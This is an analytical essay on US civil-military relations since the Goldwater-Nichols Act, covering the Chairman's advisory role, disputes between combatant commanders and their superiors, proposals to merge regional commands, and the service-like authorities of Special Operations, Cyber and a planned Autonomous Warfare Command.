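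Clinton's failed attempt in 1993 to let gay people serve openly is Kohn's best example of a President who could not get his policy carried out. Powell and the other chiefs opposed the change, and so did Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces, and Congress wrote the restriction into law later that year. In 2010 another Chairman, Admiral Mike Mullen, told senators that he personally favored letting gay people serve openly, and Congress voted for repeal that December. On this issue, a Chairman's opinion mattered largely because members of Congress could use it to support their own positions.

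Some officers worried more about the Act's effect on dissent within the military. Bourne thought the Act had raised the Chairman almost to the level of the Secretary. A service chief may still send the President a dissent, but Bourne expected that a chief who did so more than once or twice in a tour would no longer be effective. The Chairman also controls the agenda of the chiefs' meetings.

Powell often met the other chiefs around a table in his office, without aides or notetakers. He told JFQ that they spoke more freely there because their service staffs were not watching. He may well have been right, but the practice left the Secretary and Congress with no record of who disagreed and why.

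By contrast, Peter Chiarelli, then an Army lieutenant colonel, argued in *Goldwater-Nichols Revisited* (1993) that the Act had not gone far enough and that Congress should abolish the Joint Chiefs and create a general staff. He pointed to bipartisan criticism of the report on the services' roles and missions that Powell had issued that year. Many readers of the report thought the chiefs had passed up a chance to restructure the services. If the Chairman had dominated the services as completely as some critics believed, he would probably have taken more away from them.

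### The law, the man and the administration

The strategist Edward Luttwak attributed the trouble to the legal authority Congress had given the Chairman. The political scientist Suzanne Nielsen contrasts this with the view of Eliot Cohen, who in 1995 attributed it to the combination of a popular, activist Chairman and a new administration with little credibility on military affairs.

The Act clearly does not make every Chairman dominant. Powell's successors provide a rough test, since they held the same office under much the same law. Kohn himself describes Generals John Shalikashvili and Hugh Shelton as fairly circumspect about speaking out on policy, and General Richard Myers as even more so. When Donald Rumsfeld became Secretary of Defense in 2001, he kept the service chiefs and the regional commanders out of his review of defense policy.

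Campbell described Powell's prominence nearly two years before Clinton took office, when Powell served under a President and a Secretary of Defense who were confident in military matters, so a weak administration cannot fully explain it either. The Act probably made a Chairman like Powell possible by letting the Chairman give his own advice and providing him with a capable staff. The Chairman's influence then depended on his skill and on how willing his civilian superiors were to overrule him.

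By his 1999 lecture, Weigley had changed his position somewhat. He argued that officers had distrusted civilians' military judgment since at least the Civil War, even when they obeyed. To explain why civil-military relations had worsened, he listed the end of the Cold War, the end of the draft, the shrinking number of civilian leaders with military experience, and officers' growing sympathy for the Republican Party, but not the 1986 Act.

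Locher defended the Act most directly. In JFQ in 1996, he divided the critics into those who sincerely worried about civilian control and those who wanted the services to regain their influence. He thought both were wrong, because the Secretary had ample power to control the Chairman. Under the old system, the chiefs had protected each other's programs, and the Secretary's civilian staff had to challenge them without independent military advice. After 1986, a Secretary could have the Chairman on his side in a dispute with the services.

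The Act also opened war planning to more civilians. According to Locher, the Joint Chiefs had let no civilian except the Secretary see a completed contingency plan. Congress gave the under secretary for policy a role in reviewing the plans, so the Secretary had expert civilian help in judging them.

By 2001, Locher was less satisfied, giving the Act an A for improving military advice but only a B-minus for strengthening civilian authority. He blamed Secretaries' reluctance to use their new powers and weaker work by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Because he had helped to write the law, his low marks are more persuasive than his high ones.

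Kohn and Locher agreed that the Joint Staff had become more capable than the Secretary's own staff. Improving the civilian staff would narrow that gap and give the Secretary a second opinion alongside the Joint Staff's. Congress could also narrow the gap by weakening the Joint Staff, but the Secretary would then get worse military advice.

### General Milley in January 2021

A Chairman can also affect events by talking to people outside the operational chain. In the 1980s Admiral William Crowe set up a personal channel to his Soviet counterpart to keep a misunderstanding from leading to war. According to Kohn, his civilian superiors apparently did not know about it.

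General Mark Milley, Chairman from 2019 to 2023, called General Li Zuocheng of China on January 8, 2021, two days after a crowd attacked the Capitol. He assured Li that the United States was stable and did not plan to attack. Christopher Miller, President Donald Trump's acting Secretary of Defense at the time, later said he had not authorized the call. Milley told the Senate in September 2021 that he had coordinated it with Miller's staff and briefed Miller afterward. He also said he had told the White House chief of staff and the Secretary of State about it on the day of the call.

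House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also called Milley on January 8 to ask what would stop Trump from ordering a nuclear attack. Milley then gathered senior officers to review the launch procedures. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in *Peril* (2021) that he told them to follow the procedure no matter what anyone said, reminded them that he was part of it, and had each officer confirm that he understood.

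The President alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and a valid order does not need the Chairman's consent. Milley testified that he knew he was outside the chain of command. He described himself as part of a "chain of communication", with a duty to make sure the President had full information before deciding.

Whether Milley overstepped depends on what he expected the officers to do. A Chairman may properly remind them to include him in a consultation that the procedures already provide for. If he meant them to hold back a valid order until he agreed, he was claiming a veto that no law gives him. Trump gave no such order, so the officers never had to act on their understanding of Milley's instructions.

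The meeting mattered because of Milley's position. The Joint Staff, which has worked for the Chairman since 1986, runs the Pentagon command center that would handle a nuclear order. The officers on duty there would find it hard to ignore him, even though he has no legal command authority. Many people were glad that somebody was watching Trump that week. But a future Chairman could use the same influence to obstruct a President whose orders were lawful and sensible, and the public might not learn of it for months.

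### Whether to give the Chairman command

When Congress reconsidered the Goldwater-Nichols Act in 2016, some people proposed putting the Chairman in the operational chain of command. They argued that a crisis can spread across several regions, while each regional commander directs forces in only one. A Chairman with command could move a carrier from the Pacific to the Middle East without waiting for the Secretary, and would bring more military experience to the decision. The change would also make him formally responsible for orders he already helps shape.

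John Hamre, who had worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1986 and later became Deputy Secretary of Defense, opposed giving the Chairman command authority in CSIS's *Keep America's Top Military Officer Out of the Chain of Command*. He mainly objected that no Chairman could command operations and still give the President objective advice about them. If the Chairman sent a carrier to the Middle East and the President asked a month later whether the move had been a mistake, the President's principal military adviser would be judging his own order.

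Hamre also feared that giving the Chairman command would turn the Joint Staff into an independent political force. He pointed to the service chiefs, whose institutions outlast each President and who build close ties with members of Congress, partly by offering benefits such as larger missions for local bases. During the debates of the 1980s, he had dismissed warnings about a German-style general staff as a negotiating tactic. He changed his mind after serving in senior posts in the department, and he thought Congress had since become weaker and more partisan.

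His further point, that Presidents must answer for how the military performs in war, is a less convincing objection. The Secretary and the combatant commanders are already in the chain of command, and voters still hold the President responsible. The argument about advice is much stronger, because a President can get operational orders carried out through many officers but has only one principal military adviser.

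The plan would also have moved partway toward the single Commander of the Armed Forces that a committee of the Joint Chiefs proposed in 1945. One officer would have been the main military adviser, controlled the Joint Staff and had authority over the combatant commanders. The House Armed Services Committee's 2016 reform proposals instead aimed to preserve the Chairman's role as "principal, independent military advisor", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2017 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) DOD Reform Proposals*. Congress changed the Chairman's term and some of his duties that year but kept the ban on command.

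### The dismissal of General Brown

On February 21, 2025, President Trump fired the Chairman, General CQ Brown, less than a year and a half into a four-year term. By law the Chairman serves at the President's pleasure, so Trump did not have to give a reason or get the Senate's consent. Secretary Pete Hegseth defended the decision, saying that other Presidents had changed military leaders and that Trump deserved to pick his own team.

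Baldor (2025), in *Former Pentagon chiefs call for hearings on military leaders' firings*, reports that five former Secretaries of Defense, who had served under Presidents of both parties, asked Congress to hold immediate hearings on the dismissals of Brown and several other senior officers. They saw no real justification for the dismissals, since Trump had nominated several of these officers for earlier posts, and concluded that his motives were purely partisan. They also urged senators to refuse to confirm any new Pentagon nominees in the meantime, including Brown's proposed successor.

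That successor was Dan Caine, a retired three-star Air Force general. The U.S. Code normally requires a Chairman to have served as Vice Chairman, as a service chief or as the head of a combatant command. Caine had held none of these posts. Trump waived the requirement, which a President can do by determining that the appointment is necessary in the national interest. The Senate confirmed Caine in April 2025 by 60 votes to 25.

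The usual rule limits the President to officers whom the Senate has already confirmed for one of the top military posts and whom Congress has had time to observe there. A waiver lets the President choose someone he trusts from a much wider group. The Senate can still reject the nominee, but it votes only after the previous Chairman has gone. Caine's waiver does not show that he was unfit for the job, and Baldor described him as widely respected in the military.

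Brown's dismissal is evidence against the fear that a Chairman could come to dominate the President. Clinton had the same legal power to remove Powell in 1993, but Kohn describes an administration that avoided almost any conflict with the military because it thought the political damage would be too great. A Chairman's popularity can therefore deter a cautious President from removing him, but it doesn't limit the President's legal power to do so.

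The opposite danger is that a Chairman who can lose the job at any time will soften unwelcome advice. This would be hard to detect, because the most important advice is private. In *PB27 Posture Written Statement*, his testimony on the fiscal year 2027 budget, the new Chairman, Caine, described his duty as giving the President and the Secretary a full range of options, with the risks of each. He wrote that once they decide, the military must carry out their orders. The statement describes the office correctly, but a Chairman who had stopped raising objections could have written the same thing.

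Congress could protect the Chairman by allowing removal only for misconduct or incapacity. Such a law might make candor safer, though it would raise a constitutional question about the President's authority as commander in chief. It would also do little for a Chairman the President did not trust, since the President would still have to receive his advice but could ignore it and rely on somebody else.

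## Regional combatant commanders and their political influence

Unlike the Chairman, a regional combatant commander commands forces. The 1986 Act increased his authority over them, and its supporters soon cited the quick victories in Panama in 1989 and the Persian Gulf in 1991 as proof that it worked.

### Panama and the Gulf War

General Maxwell Thurman took over Southern Command in September 1989, when the United States was close to fighting Manuel Noriega, Panama's military ruler. Thurman put one officer, Army Lieutenant General Carl Stiner, in charge of planning and leading an invasion. Early on December 20, Stiner's forces struck more than two dozen targets at nearly the same time. Noriega surrendered two weeks later. Twenty-three US service members died, and most estimates put Panamanian deaths at several hundred.

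In Grenada six years earlier, no single officer had commanded both the Army and Marine ground units. In Panama, Stiner commanded all US forces in the operation, as Congress had hoped one officer would. But Thurman also had other advantages. About 13,000 US troops were already in the country, planners had worked on the operation for many months, and some units had rehearsed their attacks. Noriega had only a few thousand combat soldiers. Having a single commander also did not prevent serious mistakes, such as an exposed attack on the airfield where Noriega kept a jet, in which four Navy SEALs died.

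The Gulf War was a much larger test. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, General Norman Schwarzkopf of Central Command eventually led more than 500,000 US troops against Iraqi forces. His aircraft bombed them for over five weeks, and his ground forces then drove them out of Kuwait in about 100 hours. He later told Congress that the Act had given him clear authority over his subordinates.

The Gulf War air campaign is the best evidence for Schwarzkopf's view. During the Vietnam War, the Air Force and Navy had split North Vietnam into separate bombing zones. Schwarzkopf instead had one Air Force general, Charles Horner, write a daily plan for the aircraft of every service. The Air Force Chief of Staff, Michael Dugan, had no command over the campaign, and Secretary Cheney fired him in September 1990 for discussing bombing plans with reporters.

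Schwarzkopf's control still had gaps. The Marines kept many of their aircraft to support their own troops. The Navy's carriers could not receive Horner's plan electronically, so couriers flew copies out to them. Incompatible radios had caused similar problems in Grenada. Schwarzkopf also kept the job of ground commander for himself. In *The Generals' War* (1995), Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor argued that poor coordination between the Army and Marine attacks helped much of Iraq's Republican Guard escape.

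Money and training probably mattered more to the US victory in the 1991 Gulf War than the Goldwater-Nichols Act. US defense spending grew by about 50 percent after inflation in the first half of the 1980s, paying for new tanks and guided weapons. The Army had also spent a decade practicing tank battles in the California desert. Iraq then gave Schwarzkopf more than five months to bring in his forces through modern Saudi ports without attacking them. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that US losses were so low because US forces used advanced weapons against an enemy that made serious mistakes, such as failing to dig in properly.

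US forces had also won quickly in Grenada under the old arrangements, so victory alone is weak evidence of the Act's effect. The Act more plausibly explains why Thurman and Schwarzkopf spent less effort than earlier commanders on settling who was in charge.

### How commanders gained diplomatic weight

In peacetime, a regional commander spends much of his time with foreign officials. He needs their permission to use bases and airspace, and they want training, equipment and protection. He travels to meet defense ministers in a military aircraft with his own staff. He can propose joint exercises, offer places at US military schools and support requests for equipment such as new radars. He also gets to know ministers who may later become president.

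A regional combatant commander's nearest counterpart at the State Department is the assistant secretary who leads a regional bureau. An assistant secretary usually flies on commercial airlines and has much less to offer. The bureau's Washington staff is typically in the low hundreds. GAO reported in 2013 that five regional commands, not counting Central Command, had about 10,100 authorized positions, or roughly 2,000 each. That was about 50 percent more than in 2001. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said in 2007 that the United States had about 6,600 professional Foreign Service officers worldwide, fewer than the crew of one carrier strike group.

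These figures exaggerate the difference in diplomatic strength. Many people at a regional command plan wars, analyze intelligence or arrange supplies, and the State Department also has civil servants and thousands of local employees at its embassies. Outreach budgets give a closer comparison. In 2009 the State Department's inspector general described a military information team with $600,000 for programs in Somalia, while the diplomat responsible had $30,000.

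The law gives diplomats some control over what commanders offer foreign governments. The Secretary of State directs the main program of military aid grants and must agree to most of the Defense Department's own programs for training and equipping foreign forces. An ambassador has authority over nearly all US government employees in a country, but not over forces under a regional commander. An ambassador who thinks a military exercise would embarrass the host government can object and take the matter to Washington.

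Africa Command shows how hard it is to keep a regional command's diplomatic and military work apart. When the Bush administration announced the command in 2007, Gates listed security cooperation and support for non-military missions ahead of military operations (Garamone, 2007, *DoD Establishing U.S. Africa Command*). *AFRICOM Evolving*, published that year in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that Ryan Henry, a senior Pentagon policy official, said nobody intended it to be an operational or combatant command. The plan also gave a State Department civilian a place in its leadership, but four years later Africa Command led the opening US air and missile strikes on Libya.

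### The debate over "proconsuls"

The journalist Dana Priest traveled with several regional commanders for a Washington Post series in 2000 and a book, *The Mission* (2003). She compared them to Rome's proconsuls, who governed provinces and commanded the armies there. After General Pervez Musharraf seized power in Pakistan in 1999, for example, he telephoned General Anthony Zinni, the head of Central Command, to explain himself. Priest reported that Southern Command had about 1,100 people, more than the Departments of State, Commerce, Treasury and Agriculture together had working on Latin America. Priest attributed the commanders' role to civilian leaders, who kept handing them tasks because the military had the people and money to do them.

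Carnes Lord, a professor at the Naval War College, used the term "proconsul" more strictly in *Proconsuls* (2012). He studied Americans who held both political and military authority abroad, including Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation of Japan, and Lucius Clay, who governed the American zone of Germany. Lord thought that delegating such authority could serve the country well when the person who held it had good judgment. Measured against MacArthur, though, most regional commanders are not proconsuls. The head of Southern Command, for example, cannot order a Latin American ministry to change its policy, as MacArthur could in Japan.

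Other writers have found the label exaggerated even in Priest's looser sense. Howard Belote, an Air Force officer, concluded in a 2004 essay that the commanders were professionals who worked within national policy, rather than proconsuls or pretenders. Shoon Murray and Anthony Quainton, a retired ambassador, asked former ambassadors about the regional commands for a 2014 book and found more cooperation than rivalry. Their answers are fairly persuasive because ambassadors would have had little reason to play down interference with their own authority.

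A command can shape policy without defying anyone. In *Rethinking Africa Command*, Sweeney (2024) examined the command's role in bureaucratic politics and proposed reducing it to a three-star headquarters under European Command. The United States could still use force in Africa, but Sweeney expected the change to make military power less prominent in U.S. relations with the continent and to make it easier to shift away from counterterrorism. A four-star commander has a seat in policy discussions and a staff that prepares military proposals every week. Diplomats with fewer people may struggle to develop alternatives as quickly, regardless of what the President would have preferred.

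### Commanders in conflict with their superiors

General Wesley Clark came closer than most regional commanders to having political backing of his own. During the 1999 war over Kosovo, he led both European Command and NATO's military forces, so he could speak for the allies as well as for his own headquarters. He pressed for attack helicopters and for planning a ground invasion, despite the doubts of Secretary of Defense William Cohen and the Joint Chiefs. The helicopters reached Albania, but Washington never let him use them in combat. A few weeks after NATO won, Clark learned that he would have to leave his post early.

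Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld asserted his authority over the regional commanders by changing their title. They had long used "commander in chief", which the Constitution gives to the President. In a memorandum of October 24, 2002, Rumsfeld reserved that title for the President and told them to call themselves commanders. The change took away none of their legal powers, though the grander title may have helped them deal with foreign governments. Rumsfeld had a more practical effect on the planning for the invasion of Iraq, where he made General Tommy Franks of Central Command repeatedly revise the existing plan toward a much smaller force.

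Admiral William Fallon resigned as head of U.S. Central Command in March 2008, after Esquire portrayed him as the man standing between President George W. Bush and a war with Iran. Fallon denied that he disagreed with the President's goals but said the impression of a disagreement had become a distraction. Defense Secretary Robert Gates accepted the resignation and called it the right decision. Bush had already bypassed Fallon on Iraq by dealing directly with General David Petraeus, who commanded there and was formally Fallon's subordinate.

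Admiral Alvin Holsey's departure from Southern Command is harder to interpret. Holsey had held the job, which usually lasts about three years, for less than a year when Secretary Hegseth announced in October 2025 that Holsey would retire at the end of the year. US forces had begun killing people on boats that the administration said were carrying drugs, and news reports said that Holsey was concerned about the strikes and that there was tension between him and Hegseth. Holsey gave no public reason for leaving. General Caine praised his work at the handover in December, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Lt. Gen. Pettus Assumes Command of SOUTHCOM; Adm. Holsey Retires*.

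If Holsey left in protest, his departure did not stop the policy. *U.S. military quietly redraws command map in the Western Hemisphere* (Peralta, 2026) reports that the strikes had killed more than 200 people by August 2026. In January of that year, US forces also entered Venezuela and deposed its president, Nicolás Maduro. General Francis Donovan now leads Southern Command, which folded the boat campaign into a new joint task force in August.

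Days after Holsey retired, it became law that a President must give Congress a reason for removing a combatant commander. House Armed Services Committee Democrats (2025) listed this requirement among measures to safeguard lawful conduct. It might not apply when a commander agrees to retire under pressure, so Congress could still receive no explanation in the cases that concern it most.

### Plans to merge the regional commands

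The December 2025 draft plan would have reduced the standing of most regional commanders by putting them under two new headquarters, which The Independent identified as U.S. International Command and U.S. Americas Command. The plan was part of Hegseth's effort to cut the number of four-star officers, according to a Washington Post story reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Officials had considered about two dozen other ideas. One would have left only six commands and put Special Operations, Space and Cyber Commands under a single headquarters, according to Outside the Beltway's *Radical Reorganization of Military Commands*.

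Supporters of a merger mostly cite the threat of a war that crosses regional boundaries. Peters argues in *It's Time To Restructure the U.S. Military's Command Plan* that the current map does not suit a strategy for deterring China. National Review's *The U.S. Military Command Plan Needs a Reboot* favors merging European, Central and Africa Commands so that one headquarters could direct a war across Eurasia. It also calls for the services to have a larger role in making strategy, which would restore some of the influence force providers lost in 1986.

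The merger would leave fewer four-star officers reporting directly to Hegseth, but one of them would have more power. The heads of the downgraded commands would have to reach him through another general, and the head of International Command would direct forces across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which three commanders now divide. This commander could probably move a destroyer from the Mediterranean to the Red Sea himself, whereas today the Secretary has to approve a transfer between European and Central Commands. The Secretary would have fewer small decisions to make, but he would also hear fewer direct arguments between commanders who want the same ship.

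Rank also affects relations with allies. Outside the Beltway points out that an American three-star would be an awkward counterpart for an allied four-star. Sweeney sees a similar loss of prestige in Africa as an advantage, because he wants the military to have a smaller role there.

Congress was already close to putting conditions on such changes when the draft became public. The defense law for fiscal year 2026 passed the House by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and Trump signed it on December 18, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. It limits how much the department can spend on merging regional commands. The department must first send Congress a detailed plan and wait 60 days, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Drafts Plan to Cut Combatant Commands to Eight, Refocus on Americas*, a digest of press reports. According to the Congressional Research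 Service, the House committee wants to extend these limits for fiscal year 2027, and the Senate committee wants to go further.

| Subject | 2026 law | House committee's 2027 bill | Senate committee's 2027 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging regional commands | Limits the funds | Would extend the limit | Would make European and Africa Commands separate by statute |
| Cutting forces in Europe below 76,000 | Requires certifications to Congress first | Would keep a similar rule | Would keep a similar rule |
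| Giving up NATO's top military post | Requires certifications to Congress first | Would keep a similar rule | Would keep a similar rule |

The Secretary could still withdraw several thousand personnel from Europe without reaching the threshold for the restrictions, because the department had more than 86,000 there in March 2026. Congress also ordered the head of European Command to submit an independent assessment of what he needs to deter an attack. This gives a regional commander something like the service chiefs' right to tell Congress what the Secretary's budget leaves out.

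The 2027 conditions are not yet law. The House passed its bill in July by 216 to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. A one-year spending limit only delays a merger, but a command written into statute would remain until Congress abolished it.

The regional commands had not merged by the summer of 2026. *Army stands up Western Hemisphere Command in major force restructure* (Sampson, 2025) reports that the Army combined its own headquarters for the Americas, with the old ones due to close formally in October. But Northern and Southern Commands remained separate. Hegseth has since turned to adding a command for autonomous warfare, and a recent memorandum set deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

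### Acting alone and acting by permission

A regional commander's power is delegated. In 2025, Lieutenant General Dagvin Anderson, the nominee for Africa Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Dagvin R. M. Anderson, USAF* that he would command forces as the Secretary of Defense directed and the President approved. A regional commander can defend his forces and carry out missions that his superiors have already approved, but he cannot lawfully start a war or refuse a valid order.

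How much a commander can do without asking for approval depends on the President. In April 2017 the US commander in Afghanistan, who served under Central Command, used one of the largest conventional bombs in the US arsenal against Islamic State tunnels. Officials said he already had the authority because President Trump had given commanders more freedom to choose strikes. A more cautious President could have required White House approval for the same bomb.

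The cases of Clark, Fallon and Holsey may make commanders look weaker than they are, because a commander who gets his way need not resign. In 2009, while President Obama was reviewing the war in Afghanistan, Petraeus, then head of Central Command, publicly supported a large, well-resourced campaign. Obama complained privately that his officers were giving him no real alternative to sending about 40,000 more troops. He sent 30,000 and set a date for starting to bring them home. Petraeus and his colleagues had done much to shape the range of options from which Obama chose.

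## Commands that both build and use forces

Regional commanders have to fight with the people and equipment that the services give them. Congress has made a partial exception for two other combatant commands, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Both have service-like authorities, which are powers to budget, buy and train that normally belong to a service. Secretary Hegseth wants a third such command for drones and other autonomous weapons.

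### Why the services neglected special operations

Special operations forces, which include the Army's Green Berets and the Navy's SEALs, work in small units on jobs such as raids, hostage rescue and training foreign fighters. The services cut these forces heavily after the Vietnam War. A service chief with a limited budget usually preferred tanks, carriers or fighter jets to a few specialized helicopters, and officers who stayed in special operations had poor chances of promotion. In 1984 the Air Force agreed to give its special operations helicopters to the Army, but members of Congress objected and the transfer never took place.

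The failed hostage rescue in Iran had shown that the military kept no standing force for such missions. In August 1986 Richard Scholtes, a retired Army major general who had led special operations forces in Grenada, told senators that conventional commanders had misused his units there. Admiral Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, offered to set up a smaller headquarters under a three-star officer. Senators Sam Nunn and William Cohen did not trust the Defense Department to protect these forces without a law.

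The Nunn-Cohen amendment became part of the defense authorization law that President Reagan signed on November 14, 1986, about six weeks after the Goldwater-Nichols Act. Congress usually leaves the list of combatant commands to the President, but the amendment required him to create one for special operations under a four-star officer. It also created a civilian assistant secretary to supervise special operations policy and a separate budget category, Major Force Program 11, so that the services could not quietly spend the money on something else.

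The department was slow to comply. It left the assistant secretary's post without a confirmed holder for well over a year, and in December 1987 Congress ordered the Secretary of the Army to do the job in the meantime. Congress also had to pass more legislation in 1988 before the new command gained real control of its budget.

### What Special Operations Command controls

The commander of U.S. Special Operations Command prepares a budget for special operations forces and controls its spending. The commander also trains these forces, writes their doctrine, decides what equipment they need and buys the items that only they use. The command requested about $14 billion for fiscal year 2025, less than 2 percent of the Defense Department's total request.

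The services still provide most of what special operations units share with other units. They recruit people, give them basic training, pay them and promote them, and they buy standard equipment. For example, the Army typically provides the basic helicopter for a special operations Chinook, and the command pays for additions such as a radar for flying low at night.

A service can still shrink its special operations forces. In 2024 the Army announced that it would cut about 3,000 positions from these units as part of a wider reduction. U.S. Special Operations Command could object, but its separate budget did not let it recruit its own soldiers.

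Special Operations Command has less control over operations than its reputation suggests. By law, the regional commander normally commands special operations missions in his region, and the head of Special Operations Command takes charge of one only if the President or the Secretary of Defense directs it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Secretary Rumsfeld gave the command a leading role in planning the worldwide campaign against terrorists, but regional commanders kept control of most operations. For most missions, then, the command is a force provider. It has an unusually small share of the military's people but more freedom than most providers in equipping them.

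U.S. Special Operations Command's control of its money and equipment has sometimes produced quick results. In 2009 the command began fitting transport planes with a cannon and guided missiles because it did not have enough gunships for Afghanistan. The first of these planes was flying there by the end of 2010. Marine commanders in Iraq had waited longer than that for the Defense Department to make mine-resistant vehicles a priority. The comparison somewhat overstates the command's speed, since it was adding weapons to existing planes.

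### A civilian with a service secretary's role

For thirty years the commander did much of the work that a service divides between its civilian secretary and its military chief. The assistant secretary supervised policy but had no clear authority over the command's budget, training and equipment. In December 2016 Congress placed the assistant secretary between the Secretary of Defense and the commander in the command's administrative chain, but not in its operational chain.

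The change has taken effect slowly. GAO reported in 2019 that the department had not set clear deadlines for expanding the assistant secretary's role or planned for the staff the office needed. The post then had no confirmed holder for about two years. In November 2020, Acting Secretary Christopher Miller ordered the assistant secretary to report directly to him. In 2021, his successor, Lloyd Austin, had the office report to the under secretary for policy again, except on organizing, training and equipping. In 2024, GAO was still recommending written policies and a workforce plan for the office, which has had dozens of staff compared with the hundreds a service secretary has.

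One aircraft purchase showed why civilian supervision matters. The command decided to buy 75 small planes for surveillance and ground attack. In December 2023, GAO found that the command had chosen that number before completing the analysis to justify it, and recommended slowing the program. The command later reduced its plan to 62, citing its budget. A regional commander who wanted 75 planes would have had to persuade a service to buy them, which takes time but forces someone with other priorities to ask whether the number makes sense. This command had set the requirement and was buying the planes itself, and the civilian office did not provide enough of the scrutiny that a service would have.

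Special Operations Command's review of misconduct, published in January 2020, found no systemic ethics problem, but concluded that the culture of its units put deployments and completing missions ahead of leadership, discipline and accountability. Pressure to deploy and complete missions had also worn down the Navy's crews in Japan. The command had been created to protect special operations forces from neglect by the services, but they were still overused.

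### Cyber Command and its borrowed teams

Secretary Gates created Cyber Command in 2009 under Strategic Command. Congress required Cyber Command's elevation to a full combatant command in the same 2016 law that strengthened the assistant secretary for special operations. President Trump announced the change in August 2017, and it took effect in May 2018.

Cyber Command defends military networks and attacks those of adversaries. It commands many of its own operations, because an attack on a foreign network may pass through computers in several regions. It therefore does more of the force employer's work than Special Operations Command usually does. On the day of the 2018 US midterm elections, according to press reports, it cut off internet access at a Russian organization that spread political propaganda online.

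Cyber Command gained a force provider's powers more gradually. Congress first gave it limited authority to buy equipment, with a cap of $75 million a year. A law passed in December 2021 then gave it control of planning and spending for the teams that carry out cyber operations. That control took effect in March 2024, when Congress passed the fiscal year 2024 appropriations, and the command took over roughly $2 billion that the services had managed.

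The services still supply the people, with uneven results. All 133 original teams had met the command's standard for full capability by May 2018, but GAO reported in 2019 that many no longer had enough trained people to meet it. In 2022 GAO found that training some of the most skilled operators took a year or more and cost between $220,000 and $500,000, but the Marine Corps had no clear rule on how long operators had to serve afterward.

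The Navy staffed many of its cyber teams with specialists in codes and signals, who then moved on to other kinds of work. In 2022, Congress ordered it to create dedicated cyber careers. A service whose leaders rise by commanding ships has little reason to keep its best programmers in one job, just as it once had little reason to promote SEALs. Pay also explains part of the shortage, because private companies compete for the same people, and a separate command does not change that.

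### One leader for two organizations

The head of Cyber Command also leads the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence. Defenders of the arrangement say it speeds up decisions. The agency may have spent years getting into a foreign network that Cyber Command wants to disable, and the attack could reveal the agency's access. One leader can weigh the military benefit against the loss of intelligence and decide at once, while two leaders who disagreed might have to take the dispute to the Secretary of Defense.

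The same example is an argument against sharing a leader, because the intelligence side then has no independent representative. The two jobs may also be too much for one person. In 2016 Congress barred the department from separating them until the Secretary and the Chairman certified that the change would not create unacceptable risks to Cyber Command. In 2022 a panel led by retired General Joseph Dunford recommended keeping the arrangement.

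Sharing a leader concentrates power in one officer, but it also lets the President remove the head of both organizations with one dismissal. President Trump did this in April 2025 when he fired General Timothy Haugh, who led both U.S. Cyber Command and the National Security Agency.

### A new force model or a new service

The department has chosen to strengthen Cyber Command instead of creating a cyber service. It approved a revised plan in November 2025, after Hegseth sent an earlier version back for more work. Under the plan, the services still recruit and employ cyber personnel, but the command gets more say in choosing, training and assigning them. The plan adds an organization to manage talent and two centers, one for advanced training and one for developing new tools. It should let specialists stay in cyber work longer.

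Supporters of a separate service think this does not solve the main problem. In 2024 Erica Lonergan and Mark Montgomery, writing for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, used interviews with more than 75 current and former officers to argue for a new service of about 10,000 people within the Department of the Army. They blamed the shortage of skilled people on the existing services' different rules for recruiting, training and promoting them. Opponents reply that a new service would bring its own headquarters and overhead, and that the existing services would still need people to defend their own networks.

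A cyber service would restore the usual division between force provider and force employer, with the service building the teams and Cyber Command using them. Congress made a similar choice for space in 2019, when it created the Space Force as a provider in the same year that Space Command returned as an employer. Strengthening Cyber Command instead would move toward having one headquarters do both.

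Congress has not created a cyber service. George Washington University's national security media site describes a more ambitious proposal, which would replace Cyber Command with a Digital Command that also handled electronic warfare and information operations. The proposal would also create a Digital Warfare Corps.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has concentrated on civilian supervision. Its defense bill for fiscal year 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would create an Under Secretary of Defense for Cyber, Information, and Networks. The under secretary would advise the Secretary on cyber matters, run the department's information technology and set policy on artificial intelligence. Officers could not take the post within seven years of leaving active duty. The new official would outrank the current assistant secretary for cyber policy but would have a much wider range of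 duties.

### The plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command

The new command grew out of dissatisfaction with how the department buys drones. The Biden administration started the Replicator program in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The program ran into technical and purchasing problems, and in 2025 the department turned it into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026).

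On April 29, 2026, Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that the department would soon announce a "sub-unified command", according to Inside Government Contracts' *Autonomy*. Such a command has forces from several services but sits under a combatant command, as US Forces Korea does. On June 11, the Senate Armed Services Committee went further, proposing a full combatant command under a four-star officer.

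Hegseth adopted the larger plan on September 30. In a speech at the Marine base at Quantico, Virginia, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" over robotic and autonomous systems for the whole military. He promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Soldiers would tell engineers what had gone wrong with a drone, and the engineers would change the drone quickly, without waiting for a new program in Washington. He also wanted spending decisions to move closer to the units doing the fighting.

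The target date for the command is October 1, 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it. Hegseth named the team after the 1415 battle in which English archers with longbows defeated a larger French army. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former energy trader and Marine who was running the Defense Innovation Unit, the department's office for working with technology companies. West supervised the oldest of these exceptions as assistant secretary for special operations from 2017 to 2019. The chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Both report directly to Hegseth.

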